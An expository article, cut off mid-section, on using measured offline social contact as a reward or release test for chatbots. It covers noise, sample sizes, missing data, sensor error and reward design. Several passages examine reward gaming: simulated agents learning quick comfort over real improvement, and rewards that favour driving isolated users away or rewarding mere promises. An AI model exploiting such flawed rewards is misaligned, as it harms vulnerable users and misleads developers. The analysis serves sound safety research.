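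Repeated reports are a bigger difficulty, because each one reveals a little more about the user. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 give a total of 52 for the year, which guarantees practically no privacy. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require 52 times as much noise in each report. Even averaged over 10,000 users, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 5 days, making the average useless.

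The developer can avoid this by asking different people each week. If every user reports only once a year, each user's total stays at 1 and each weekly average keeps its SD of 0.1 day. Comparing two versions of the chatbot every week would then take 1.04 million willing users a year. If only one in six agreed, as in the German app study, the developer would have to ask more than six million, which is feasible for the largest chatbot companies but not for a small companion app.

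## Estimating how much noise the signal carries

A developer that adds random numbers to users' reports for privacy knows how much noise that adds, but it has to estimate noise from other sources, and the remedy depends on the source. Suppose a user saw friends on four days last week. If she miscounts and reports five, and could just as easily report one too few next week, the error is random. If her phone counts the television as company, it will overstate her contact every week, which is systematic error. If she ignores the question, her data are missing. In another week, she might correctly report six days because her brother was visiting. Like exams, illnesses and holidays, his visit changed her social contact for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

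### Why averaging removes only random error

Random errors and the noise added for privacy largely cancel in an average over many users, because they make some reports too high and others too low. Systematic errors all go in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. If television adds half a day to every phone's report, the average will be half a day too high however many users there are.

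Comparing two groups of users removes some systematic error. If the phones add half a day to both groups' averages, subtracting one average from the other cancels the extra half day. But if the phones miss a quarter of all visits, a true difference of 0.4 day between the groups will look like 0.3. Subtraction also fails when the error differs between the groups, for example because one version of the chatbot gets people to carry their phones more often.

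Outside causes that affect one user at a time, such as flu or a visiting brother, behave like random error in a large group, but causes that affect many users at once don't. In the German study by Haucke and colleagues, which ran during the pandemic, people's evening loneliness was about 5.5 points higher on a 100-point scale during lockdown. Daytime loneliness was about 3 points lower on Saturdays than on Mondays. Both differences are larger than the drop in loneliness that accompanied one standard deviation more social contact than usual. A developer that replaced its model on a Friday and compared the weekend with the days before could therefore easily mistake the usual Saturday drop in loneliness for an effect of the new model.

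An A/B test controls for differences between weekends, because both groups go through the same one. Random assignment does not fix missing data, because users stop answering after the developer assigns them to a group.

### Reliability and sample size

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error. At a reliability of 0.5, half the variance in users' scores is noise. One way to estimate reliability is to ask some users about the same week twice, a day apart, and correlate their answers. This probably overestimates it, since people remember what they said the day before.

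The change in score between two weeks is usually less reliable than either week's score, because subtraction combines the errors of both. If the scores each have a reliability of ρ and correlate at *r*, the reliability of the change is (ρ − r)/(1 − r). With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the change has a reliability of only 0.5.

Noise also makes a chatbot's effect look smaller. The effect in days stays the same, but the scores spread out more, so the effect shrinks relative to their spread. If the effect is *d* standard deviations of people's true contact, then:

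effect in the noisy measure = d√ρ

The size of the effect determines how many people a trial needs. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, which statisticians call 80% power, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error. Rearranging gives:

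people per group ≈ 15.7/d²

For a noisy measure, the developer replaces the effect size d with d√ρ, where ρ is the measure's reliability. Halving the reliability doubles the number of people needed, while halving the effect quadruples it. The table applies the formulas to the increase in in-person interactions when people gave up AI assistants (0.183 SD) and to a much smaller effect of changing a chatbot's manner (0.04 SD). The last column is the chance that a random person from the group with more contact scores higher than a random person from the other group.

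| Effect | Reliability | People per group | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.183 SD | 1 | about 470 | 55% |
| 0.183 SD | 0.5 | about 940 | 54% |
| 0.04 SD | 1 | about 9,800 | 51% |

These approximations assume equal groups, independent users, one measurement at the end and no dropouts. If a fifth of the participants drop out, a study would need to recruit about 590 people per group instead of 470. The 0.183 already includes any noise in the trial's questionnaire, so 470 people per group would be enough with a measure as reliable as that questionnaire, and 940 with one half as reliable.

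Zhao and colleagues had only about 310 people per group. Even if the true effect were exactly 0.183 SD, an identical trial would therefore reach significance only about two times in three. If the true effect were half as large, a new trial would need about 1,900 people per group.

A developer can reduce these numbers in two ways. One is to average several reports from each user. If one report has reliability ρ, the average of *k* reports has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so seven daily reports with a reliability of 0.3 give a weekly average with a reliability of 0.75. This assumes that errors are independent from day to day, but a user who wrongly counts her podcast as company will probably do so all week, and averaging would not remove that error.

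The other way is to adjust for users' starting scores with a regression, which is better than subtracting them from the final scores. If the starting and final scores correlate at *r*, the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people as it would without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.7, that is about half.

### A warmer chatbot for a month

The 0.04 comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. To do this, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. The versions ranged from one that was formal and impersonal to one that joked, simulated emotions and talked about itself as a new friend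 might.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned roughly 400 to each version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed their personal lives or British politics, and whether the model had memory of earlier conversations.

Before and after the month, participants completed questionnaires that included the six-item Lubben scale and an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The researchers combined the answers on loneliness and social connectedness into a score they call social health. People who used the relationship-seeking versions scored 0.04 SD higher than those who used the relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This interval is compatible with a very slight harm, no effect or a small benefit.

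The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on people's social health, but it did affect how they felt about the chatbot. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people placed the relationship-seeking version about 14 points closer to "friend," and they were sadder when each week's conversations with it ended.

Kirk and colleagues' interval is narrower than expected for about 800 people per group, most likely because they adjusted for starting scores. With a similar adjustment, a trial could detect a true effect of 0.04 SD with perhaps 3,500 people per group instead of 9,800. Most psychology studies recruit far fewer people than that, but a company with millions of consenting users could easily recruit enough.

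The 0.183 effect of removing a chatbot is more than four times the 0.04 effect of changing its manner, but the first figure is for in-person interaction and the second is for social health. The outcomes closest to social health in Zhao and colleagues' trial were loneliness and a measure of social support based on the Lubben scale, which each improved by about 0.10 SD. The gap between that and 0.04 is smaller, and the two trials' margins of error overlap. Kirk and colleagues also varied warmth, and a chatbot that encouraged people to see their friends might have a larger effect. Still, a developer should plan for the possibility that changing a chatbot's manner affects contact far less than removing the chatbot.

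One user's social activity in a week is therefore almost no evidence of the effect of one conversation. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had about 20 conversations each. If the whole 0.04 SD difference were real and each conversation contributed equally, one conversation would account for 0.002 SD, which would take about 3.9 million people per group to detect. If a developer rewarded every reply a user received before a sociable week, the rewards would mostly reflect chance.

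A recent French trial is closer to the necessary scale. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), researchers in the CESifo economics research network followed 12,365 adults for 28 days. They asked half to have personal conversations with AI chatbots while the others went about their normal lives. The chatbot group spent less time in person with friends and family, ate more meals alone and reported more loneliness.

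With about 6,200 people per group, a simple comparison has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. The trial is therefore good evidence about the direction of the effect, though the effects could be very small. It compared having these conversations with not having them, a bigger change than a developer would make by retraining a chatbot. Without adjusting for starting scores, the trial would be slightly too small to detect an effect of 0.04 SD.

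### Refusals, skipped questions and dropouts

Gaps in the data add uncertainty as well as reducing the sample. In Haucke and colleagues' study, only 189 of the 280 participants agreed to transfer the requested phone data, and some went without their activity monitors during the day or at night. The researchers mainly used multiple imputation, filling each gap 100 times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data so that the results reflected uncertainty about the missing values. They also reran the analysis without the incomplete records.

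Some findings depended on the method. The table shows how many points loneliness rose or fell, on a 100-point scale, for each standard deviation increase in the behavior.

| Behavior | Gaps filled in | Incomplete records dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Using messaging apps more than other people | +2.83, significant | +2.75, not significant |
| Using messaging apps more than one usually does | +1.17, significant | +1.08, not significant |
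| Being more physically active than other people | −1.30, not significant | −3.86, significant |
| Sleeping more efficiently than one usually does | −0.32, not significant | −0.84, significant |

The messaging estimates barely changed, but dropping records left too little data to be sure of them. The estimates for activity and sleep more than doubled, which suggests that people with complete records differed from the rest. Someone who wears an activity monitor day and night for a week may well have a more regular life than someone who leaves it off.

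Imputation is usually the better choice, but it works only if the recorded data explain who has gaps. Statisticians call such data "missing at random," though the gaps can follow a pattern as long as the recorded data account for it. Suppose people who hardly ever call anyone are embarrassed to share their call logs. Imputation would fill their gaps with the calls of similar people who did share, and so overstate how much they call. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether this has happened.

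A developer can at least calculate how much the people who dropped out would have to differ from those who stayed to explain a measured effect. Zhao and colleagues assumed that data in the deactivation trial were missing at random. About a quarter of the controls dropped out, so to explain the whole 0.183 SD effect, they would have to have been about 0.7 SD more sociable at the end than the controls who stayed, which seems unlikely. A 0.04 SD effect could be explained by a gap of about 0.16 SD, which would be unremarkable. Detecting a small effect therefore requires nearly complete data as well as many people. Dropout was less of a problem for Kirk and colleagues, since about 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end and dropout did not differ between the versions.

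If users decide whether to share their data before the developer assigns them to a version, the comparison between versions is still fair, but only for people who agree to share. A developer who applies the result to everyone would be training the chatbot on a minority, and a style that helps trusting, sociable users might annoy the ones who refused.

Dropouts can also raise the average score when no one's social contact has changed. Suppose 50 users report contact on five days a week and 50 on one day, for an average of 3. A new version of the chatbot asks about people's friends so often that half of the isolated users stop answering. The average of the remaining 75 reports is 3.7. If the developer ignores missing answers, training will favor the version that drove isolated users away from the survey. Counting a missing answer as zero contact instead penalizes the chatbot whenever someone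 is too busy with friends to reply.

A developer should therefore compare the response rates of different versions as well as their scores, and be suspicious of any version that changes both. The developer can also pick some of the users who didn't respond at random and pay them to answer. Their answers give a rough idea of what the others would have said, though some people won't answer even when paid.

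Sensor data also has gaps. In *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a four-year study of American students, an average of 14.5% of the location features were missing because of empty batteries, failed transfers, withdrawn permissions and similar problems. The researchers filled gaps with median values where their algorithms needed a complete record. This method is simple, but it makes the unusual weeks that a developer wants to find look more ordinary.

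### Sensing models in a new year or country

A model that infers something from phone data can look accurate in one study and be inaccurate in another. To test this, Xu and colleagues collected data from students for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The students' phones recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and wristbands recorded steps and sleep. The four datasets cover 497 students, some of whom took part in more than one year.

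The researchers tested how well 18 algorithms predicted whether a student reported at least mild symptoms of depression. They used balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best algorithm scored 0.691 when it trained on the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the rest of the same spring. The same algorithm scored 0.502 when it trained on three years and predicted the fourth. No algorithm scored above 0.547 on an unseen year.

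New students can't fully explain the drop. When the researchers used only students who had taken part in several years, training on one year and testing on another, the algorithm scored 0.494, compared with 0.691 before. Something else had changed between years. The pandemic accounts for part of the change, since students' daily steps fell by nearly half after the 2020 lockdown. But a simple model correctly identified which of the four years a day's data came from 91% of the time, and it could still often distinguish the years after the researchers rescaled each student's data to that student's own range.

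Later methods have improved on this only slightly. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to describe two weeks of phone data in words and then predict a student's score from the description alone. On unseen years of the same data, its predictions of anxiety were off by an average of 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.28 for the best earlier method and 1.35 for ordinary linear regression. More encouragingly, the model worked about as well when trained on one university's data and tested on a separate study with different sensors. *PULSE* (2026) and *OAK-Mind* (2026), which present other systems that interpret phone data with language models, still describe generalization to new settings as a challenge.

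Company is easier to observe from outside than depression or anxiety, so detecting social contact might generalize better. *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez, 2023) is the closest test. It used phone data from 581 young adults in Britain, Denmark, Italy, Mongolia and Paraguay, who reported over four weeks whether they were alone. Given a random moment alone and a random moment in company, models trained on all five countries had a 68% chance of ranking the two correctly for people not in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

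Models trained in one country and tested in another did worse, with scores between 50% and 63%. They did not reliably do better when the two countries were close together. A model trained in Britain scored 54% in Denmark, while one trained in Mongolia scored 63% in Paraguay. Models trained on four countries and tested on the fifth came closer to the score of the fifth country's own model, but the gap was still almost 13 points for Mongolia.

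The researchers got a far better result, about 95%, when the model had also trained on some of the user's own reports. This is the strongest argument for personalizing a contact detector, but participants supplied about 370 reports each on average, and sensors are supposed to remove that kind of burden. Part of the gain may come from the model learning who is usually alone, much as Jafarlou and colleagues' model may have learned who was usually lonely.

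A detector's accuracy determines how much of a real change it can show. Suppose it labels each moment as alone or in company, and its balanced accuracy *b* is the same for both versions of the chatbot. The measured difference between the versions is then 2*b* − 1 times the true difference. If users of one version spend 5 percentage points more of their time in company, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 will show a difference of 4 points. A detector at 0.55 will show half a point, and the developer will need about 100 times as many people as with a perfect detector.

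If the detector's accuracy isn't the same for everyone, the error becomes systematic. A detector trained on American students may consistently overcount or undercount the social activity of retired users or users in Mongolia, and its accuracy may drift when people change jobs, phones or habits. A developer would need to keep asking a random sample of users in each country whether the detector is right.

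### What sensing errors do to a learning app

Some health apps already adapt to what phone sensors detect, such as whether a user seems stressed. In *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023) simulated an app of this kind to find out what happens when the sensor is wrong. To encourage walking, the app could send a message written for a stressed person, one for a relaxed person, a general message or nothing at each time step. The reward was the number of extra steps the simulated user walked.

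A message that fitted the user's state added as many as 200 steps, and a general one added as many as 50. A message written for the wrong state added none and made the user more likely to abandon the app for good. Users also got used to messages, so each one had less effect if the app had sent many recently.

When the sensor misjudged the user's state about 40% of the time, two common reinforcement learning algorithms trained on this problem each earned roughly half as much reward as they did with a perfect sensor. The loss came partly from wasted messages and partly from users who quit.

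Both algorithms did better when they received the sensor's probability, such as "60% likely to be stressed," instead of only its best guess. With a sensor that was wrong 17% of the time, this added more than 500 steps per simulated user, compared with roughly 3,000 in total under perfect conditions. The algorithms had learned to stay silent when the sensor's reading was uncertain. The advantage lasted up to an error rate of about 30% and disappeared at 41%, where the probabilities contained little information. A chatbot developer could likewise keep a contact detector's probabilities instead of rounding each one to "alone" or "in company."

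The choice of algorithm mattered most when the app had no data on how tired of messages the user was or how close to quitting. Even with a perfect stress sensor, hiding this information cut the reward of a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible action, from about 3,000 steps to 1,500. REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly, lost much less. This is mildly reassuring, because developers usually train chatbots with methods related to REINFORCE, and chatbots also lack information about most of their users' lives. But REINFORCE needed many more simulated users to learn from, and Karine and colleagues set no realistic limit on how many it got.

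The simulation was also easier than learning from human contact would be, because the app misjudged the user's state but always counted steps correctly. A reward based on human contact would itself contain errors. Random errors slow learning but don't change which replies earn the most on average, so a developer with enough users can compensate by collecting more data. Systematic errors do change which replies earn the most. If a detector counts sitting in a busy café as social contact, the chatbot will learn to recommend cafés, and more data won't correct the mistake.

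## Turning the measurement into a reward

Suppose a developer knows fairly accurately that a user had company on three days last week. To train the chatbot, the developer has to turn that count into a reward for each reply the chatbot wrote to that user. There are many ways to do this, and some would reward the chatbot for things it didn't do.

### What developers say they reward

OpenAI, Meta, Replika and Slingshot AI have each described what they train or test their chatbots for, and none mentions a reward based on whether users later spent time with other people. Hinge learns from offline meetings, but it uses them to recommend dates, not to train a chatbot.

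OpenAI has gone furthest in specifying what ChatGPT should write. In October 2025 it changed the default model to recognize when someone treats ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people, as Search Engine Journal summarized the update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the safety tests for every future model, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to encouraging teenagers' offline relationships. But OpenAI's evaluations and the clinicians who review them assess the replies, not whether users then contact anyone.

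Slingshot AI is more specific about how it trains Ash. According to *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a page by its computing provider Nebius, the largest part of Ash's reward comes from a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. Slingshot adds scores from a general language model and signals from users, such as ratings, turns of phrase and whether they return to the app. When it launched Ash in July 2025, Slingshot also mentioned "longer-term signals" from the conversation. Returning to the app is the only one of these signals that concerns what users do after a conversation, and it would lower Ash's reward when someone stopped using the app because they no longer needed it. Neither description includes the survey answers about visits and phone calls from Ash's trial.

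Replika, a companion app, has the most ambitious stated goal. Its chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, wants to help users "flourish in real life" with an AI that nudges them to reach out to people they know. In *Replika is building your next friend*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, his predecessor, Eugenia Kuyda, proposed giving AI companions a "human flourishing metric" that would cover deep social connections, health, purpose and financial stability. When the interviewer asked what Replika actually trained on, Kuyda named a collection of conversations that make people feel better, written principles for the people who create training examples, and user feedback.

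Replika may soon have the data for such a metric. In *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Kuyda told Rödder that the company was testing a version that can connect to a user's email, calendar and chats. She had also objected on the podcast that people are sometimes better off alone, or without a particular friend, and this objection applies to any reward for contact.

Meta's experience suggests one reason for the gap between goals and rewards. Nie and colleagues tried to predict five reactions to a chatbot's replies, such as emoji and written feedback. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used only two of them, only to select training examples. They describe how to use such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Offline social activity, such as visiting a sister, is a much slower and noisier signal than an emoji.

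### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should try anyway. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, and no rating of a single reply would reveal that.

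They suggest asking users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret or progress toward a goal. Developers would use the answers for evaluation first and for training only after validating them. Of the training signals they describe, the one that takes the fewest resources is a score for features of a reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A value model, which predicts the outcome partway through a conversation, takes more. Comparing whole conversations by their later results takes the most.

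The paper is a position paper, with no formula, no weights for competing goals and no experiment. Its outcomes include better relationships but not the amount of social contact. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers can be sparse and biased. They reply that developers already train on engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. That is a good argument for measuring long-term outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because errors in a measure matter more once a model is trained to raise it.

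Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Most of them work at Google, though they are writing about the field, not Google's products. They observe that studies of AI's long-term effects usually appear after a model is finished and rarely influence its training. Diary studies and panels are hard to run at scale, and many other things influence users' lives, so researchers struggle to trace an outcome to something the model did.

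Denton and colleagues don't offer a formula either, but they draw a useful warning from recommendation algorithms. When platforms realized that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted, many switched to "long-term value," which they mostly measured as long-term retention. A developer that found weekly contact too noisy could easily switch to retention too.

Only one of these proposals includes an experiment. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a user whose loneliness drifts over time. Comforting the user brings relief, but repeated comfort adds to a hidden total of harm. The researchers trained some agents on engagement and others on long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement learned to provide quick relief without improving the user's underlying state.

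The simulation shows that the failure follows from the researchers' assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that comfort harms users. The simulation also gives researchers the exact level of each user's loneliness, so they can reward an agent for reducing it, whereas real developers have to rely on a questionnaire that some users skip.

### Two health apps that reward behavior

Health apps are the closest working precedent, because some of them already learn from what users do after reading a message. HeartSteps encourages people to walk. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes:

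reward = ln(steps in the next 30 minutes)

With a logarithm, doubling the steps always adds the same amount. Going from 100 steps to 200 adds 0.69, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single long run doesn't outweigh many short walks. (In practice an app has to add a small constant first, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

On this reward alone, the app would send too many suggestions. In an earlier trial, 37 inactive adults received them at random for 42 days, and the effect on walking shrank the longer people took part. Liao and colleagues therefore keep a running total they call the dosage:

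new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision

A user who got a suggestion every time would approach a dosage of 20. If the suggestions then stopped, the dosage would take almost three days to fall by half. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion at the current dosage would reduce future walking. The more likely the immediate gain is to exceed that reduction, the more likely the algorithm is to send the suggestion. The probability of sending one never reaches 0 or 100%, so researchers can always compare similar moments with and without a suggestion.

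Oralytics does something similar for brushing teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, use an electric toothbrush that records time and pressure. Twice a day, an hour before the user normally brushes, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The reward has two parts:

brushing quality = the smaller of 180 and (seconds spent brushing − seconds pressing too hard)

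reward = brushing quality − message cost

Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the team didn't want to encourage overbrushing, so someone who brushes for 240 seconds with perfect pressure scores only 180.

The app can subtract two penalties from the reward, separately or together, but only when it sends a message. The first applies if the user has been brushing well (a weighted average above 111 seconds over the past week) and has received messages at more than about half of the recent opportunities. The second applies if she has received them at more than about 80%, however well she brushes.

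The reward includes a penalty for sending messages because the algorithm considers only the next brushing session. Trella and colleagues assume that a message never makes that session worse, so without the penalty there would be little reason ever to skip a message, and users would stop reading them. The team uses the penalty only to help the algorithm learn, and still judges the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

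A chatbot developer could copy this separation by penalizing frequent suggestions in the reward but measuring only offline contact in the evaluation. Setting the penalty would be difficult, though. Trella and colleagues tuned their penalties in a simulation based on 13 people's brushing. Neither those people nor an earlier group of 32 had received any messages, so the team had to assume how users would react to them.

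Both papers are about design. Trella and colleagues wrote before their trial began, and Liao and colleagues wrote while theirs was still running, so neither paper reports how much healthier users became by the end. Real patients did use the apps. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) lists clinical trials of HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves, a similar app for young adults who use cannabis. In all three, the algorithm decides only whether to send a message.

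### From one message to an open conversation

| | HeartSteps | Oralytics | A chatbot rewarded for contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Send a suggestion or not | Send a message or not | Every word of every reply |
| Frequency | Five times a day | Twice a day | Whenever the user writes |
| Measurement | Steps, from a wristband | Time and pressure, from a toothbrush | Contact, from questions or phone sensors |
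| Delay | 30 minutes | About an hour | Days or weeks |

HeartSteps only decides whether to send a suggestion, so it can try both options on the same person dozens of times. A chatbot can't build up that kind of record because it hardly ever writes the same reply twice. The longer delay is also a problem, since more things can affect whom someone sees in a week than whether she starts walking in the half hour after a suggestion.

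An app can avoid the delay by using what users say they will do as the reward. In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Indian students an app called LogMe for two weeks. Every hour during the day, it asked what they were doing and who they were with, then suggested a task, such as a short walk or calling a loved one. Students could answer "yes," "no" or "yes, but not feasible right now," and the algorithm learned to suggest tasks they would accept.

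The researchers told students that they didn't have to do the tasks, and didn't track whether they did, so the algorithm could earn a reward for a phone call even if the student never made it. LogMe also recorded the time, length and direction of ordinary calls, so the researchers could have used it to check some of the students' answers within the hour. A chatbot developer under pressure to get quick results might also be tempted to reward a reply like "Good idea, I'll call her", because it arrives in seconds.

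### One suggestion, three users

Normal chatbot training rarely has to compare one user with another, because annotators choose between two replies to the same message. Offline social contact can't be compared this way, because a user gets one reply and lives through the week once. The developer has to find something else to compare her week with.

Suppose a chatbot suggests to three users that they invite somebody for a walk. The first is sociable and has company six days a week. The second is isolated and has company one day a week. The third also used to have company six days a week, but her husband died last month and most of their friends were his. The numbers in the table are invented, and in real life nobody could fill in the second row.

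| Days with company | Sociable | Isolated | Bereaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual week | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| This week without the suggestion | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| This week with the suggestion | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| **True effect** | **0** | **+1** | **+2** |
| Reward: level | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward: level, capped at 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward: change from usual week | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Reward: drops only | 0 | 0 | −3 |

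Rewarding the level gives the chatbot the most credit for the sociable user, whom it didn't affect. A cap narrows the gap between users but doesn't change their order. Rewarding the change scores the first two users correctly, but it gives the bereaved user's week a −3, a heavy penalty for the suggestion in the case where it helped most. Penalizing only drops gives that week the same −3, so the chatbot is still penalized for the effects of a death.

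With enough data, training could correct for this. Some bereaved users would get the suggestion and score −3, and others would get a different reply and score −5, so training would favor the suggestion. But few users in any round of training are recently bereaved, and the developer may not know which ones they are, so training would usually compare her −3 with another user's 0.

Random assignment solves this more directly. Suppose the developer gives the suggestion to a random half of a large group in which the three kinds of user are equally common. Those who get it average 3.67 days with company and the others 2.67, so the effect is 1 day. Using changes instead gives averages of −0.67 and −1.67, and the effect is still 1 day. With a control group, the choice between level and change affects only how noisy the estimate is. Penalizing only drops gives an effect of 0.67, because it leaves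 out the isolated user's extra day.

With this approach, the developer learns that the suggestion helped on average, but not that it did nothing for sociable users, unless the developer also compares subgroups.

### How losing isolated users can raise the score

Rewarding the level has a worse fault when the chatbot can influence who keeps using it. Imagine 100 sociable users who have company on six days a week and 100 isolated users who have company on one, for an average of 3.5 days. A new version of the chatbot ends long late-night conversations early. Nobody's social life changes, but 60 of the isolated users find it cold and leave. The average among the remaining 140 users rises to 4.6.

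The new version's average has risen by more than a day a week because the chatbot drove away the people the reward was meant to help. Training on this average would keep making the chatbot less appealing to isolated people. Unanswered surveys cause the same error, but a developer can at least see that a current user hasn't answered, while someone who has deleted the app may drop out of the data altogether.

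The error can also occur when nobody leaves. If sociable people mostly choose a work assistant and isolated people mostly choose a companion character, the assistant will score higher regardless of what either AI writes. The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would have this problem, since people who ask for a coach probably differ from those who don't.

Randomizing users between versions removes the error, as long as the developer counts everyone it assigned. In the example, each version would start with the same mix of people, and the developer would email a survey to those who left. Both averages would then be 3.5, so the difference would be zero. For an optional mode, the developer could randomize only among people who ask for it, perhaps by having some of them wait a month.

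If the people who left don't answer the email, the error returns. Measuring changes in contact instead of levels would help in this example, because nobody's contact changed, so the average change is zero whoever is missing. It would not help if users tended to leave during bad weeks.

### Baselines, caps and time windows

The "usual week" needs a definition too. If the developer measures it at sign-up, when people are often at a low point, the chatbot will get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. A fixed baseline also goes out of date when someone has a baby or moves to another city.

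A baseline that moves with the user avoids that, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for sustaining an improvement. If an isolated user goes from one day of company a week to three, the chatbot earns a reward only until three days becomes her normal week. If the developer also ignores drops, a user who alternates between one day and three could earn the chatbot two points every other week indefinitely. The developer can prevent this by penalizing drops as much as increases are rewarded.

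A cap on the reward limits how far the chatbot will push users to socialize. Oralytics could base its cap on dental advice, but there is no recommended weekly amount of social activity. The best substitute is a goal the user sets.

Caps and logarithms also keep unusual weeks from dominating the reward. If the measure is the number of people a user talked to, a wedding with 120 guests counts 40 times as much as a dinner with three friends. If the reward is ln(1 + people), it counts about 3.5 times as much. The same formula adds 0.69 for the first person someone talks to in a week and less than 0.09 for the eleventh, so the chatbot gains more reward by helping users who have nobody. Choosing this formula is a value judgment as well as a statistical convenience, and the developer should make it deliberately.

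The time window determines which effects count. HeartSteps can use half an hour because a prompt to walk either leads to a walk soon or not at all. With a two-day window, a chatbot that persuades a user to call her sister on Tuesday instead of Sunday would get credit for an extra call, though it only changed the day. A one-week window would include both days, so it would show no increase, and it would always include one weekend.

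A one-week window could miss a benefit that builds slowly and overrate one that fades as the novelty wears off. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the social gap between people who gave up AI assistants and people who didn't was still widening after two weeks, while the benefit of HeartSteps' suggestions faded over six weeks. Training could use weekly figures, but someone should check after two or three months whether the gains have lasted.

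### Sharing credit among conversations

A user might have 15 conversations with the AI in a week, about taxes, a rash, a birthday present and her mother. If she saw more people than expected that week, the developer has to decide which conversations get the credit.

The simplest rule gives all 15 conversations the same reward. It favors none of them unfairly, but the effects of irrelevant conversations cancel out only over an enormous number of users. Giving more credit to recent conversations is arbitrary, since Monday's chat about whom to invite matters more to Saturday's dinner than Friday's question about oven temperatures. Crediting only conversations that mention other people reduces the noise, but it gives the chatbot no credit if it helped by finishing a spreadsheet early enough for her to go out.

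A value model like the one Anderson and colleagues describe could divide the credit more sensibly. After reading each conversation, it would update its prediction of how many days that week the user will have company. Suppose the prediction starts at 3.0, rises to 3.1 after a conversation on Monday, stays there after one on Tuesday, and reaches 3.4 after one on Thursday. The user ends up having company on four days. Monday's conversation gets a credit of 0.1, Tuesday's gets none, and Thursday's gets 0.3. No conversation gets credit for the remaining 0.6, because it came from something the model didn't predict, such as a friend's visit.

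The credits and the remainder always add up to the actual result minus the first prediction. Anderson and colleagues favor this method, called potential-based shaping, because it gives frequent feedback without changing which policy is best overall. They note that it doesn't help decide what the goal should be. It also depends on good predictions. If the prediction rises sharply whenever a user promises to call someone, and the developer leaves out the remainder, training will reward promises much as LogMe did.

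HeartSteps suggests a cruder but probably more reliable solution. When a user mentions a free evening or a task that is easier with two people, the developer could randomly decide whether the reply includes a suggestion to ask somebody along, and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. The developer can then estimate the suggestion's average effect on the user's offline social activity over the following week. Over time the chatbot could learn when such suggestions help and when they only annoy, but it would learn nothing about the rest of its behavior.

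### A reward, a release test or a limit

Privacy and noise are both reasons to use group averages instead of individual rewards, but a group average is a poor training signal. It gives one number for a whole version of the chatbot, so developers can't tell from it which of a million replies to change.

A developer could still use measurements of offline contact by adapting Meta's method for engagement. Nie and colleagues couldn't train directly on how much people used the product, so they trained on other signals and measured engagement in an A/B test of each new version. Similarly, the developer could train several versions on ratings of individual replies, for example by clinicians, and randomly assign users to them for a month or more. It would then use the contact measurements to help decide which version to release. This would use them a few times a year instead of millions of times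 a day, so the model would have far less opportunity to learn to exploit their flaws.

Contact could also be a limit instead of a goal. With a reward, the developer adds contact to the other signals at some weight:

total reward = helpfulness + weight × contact

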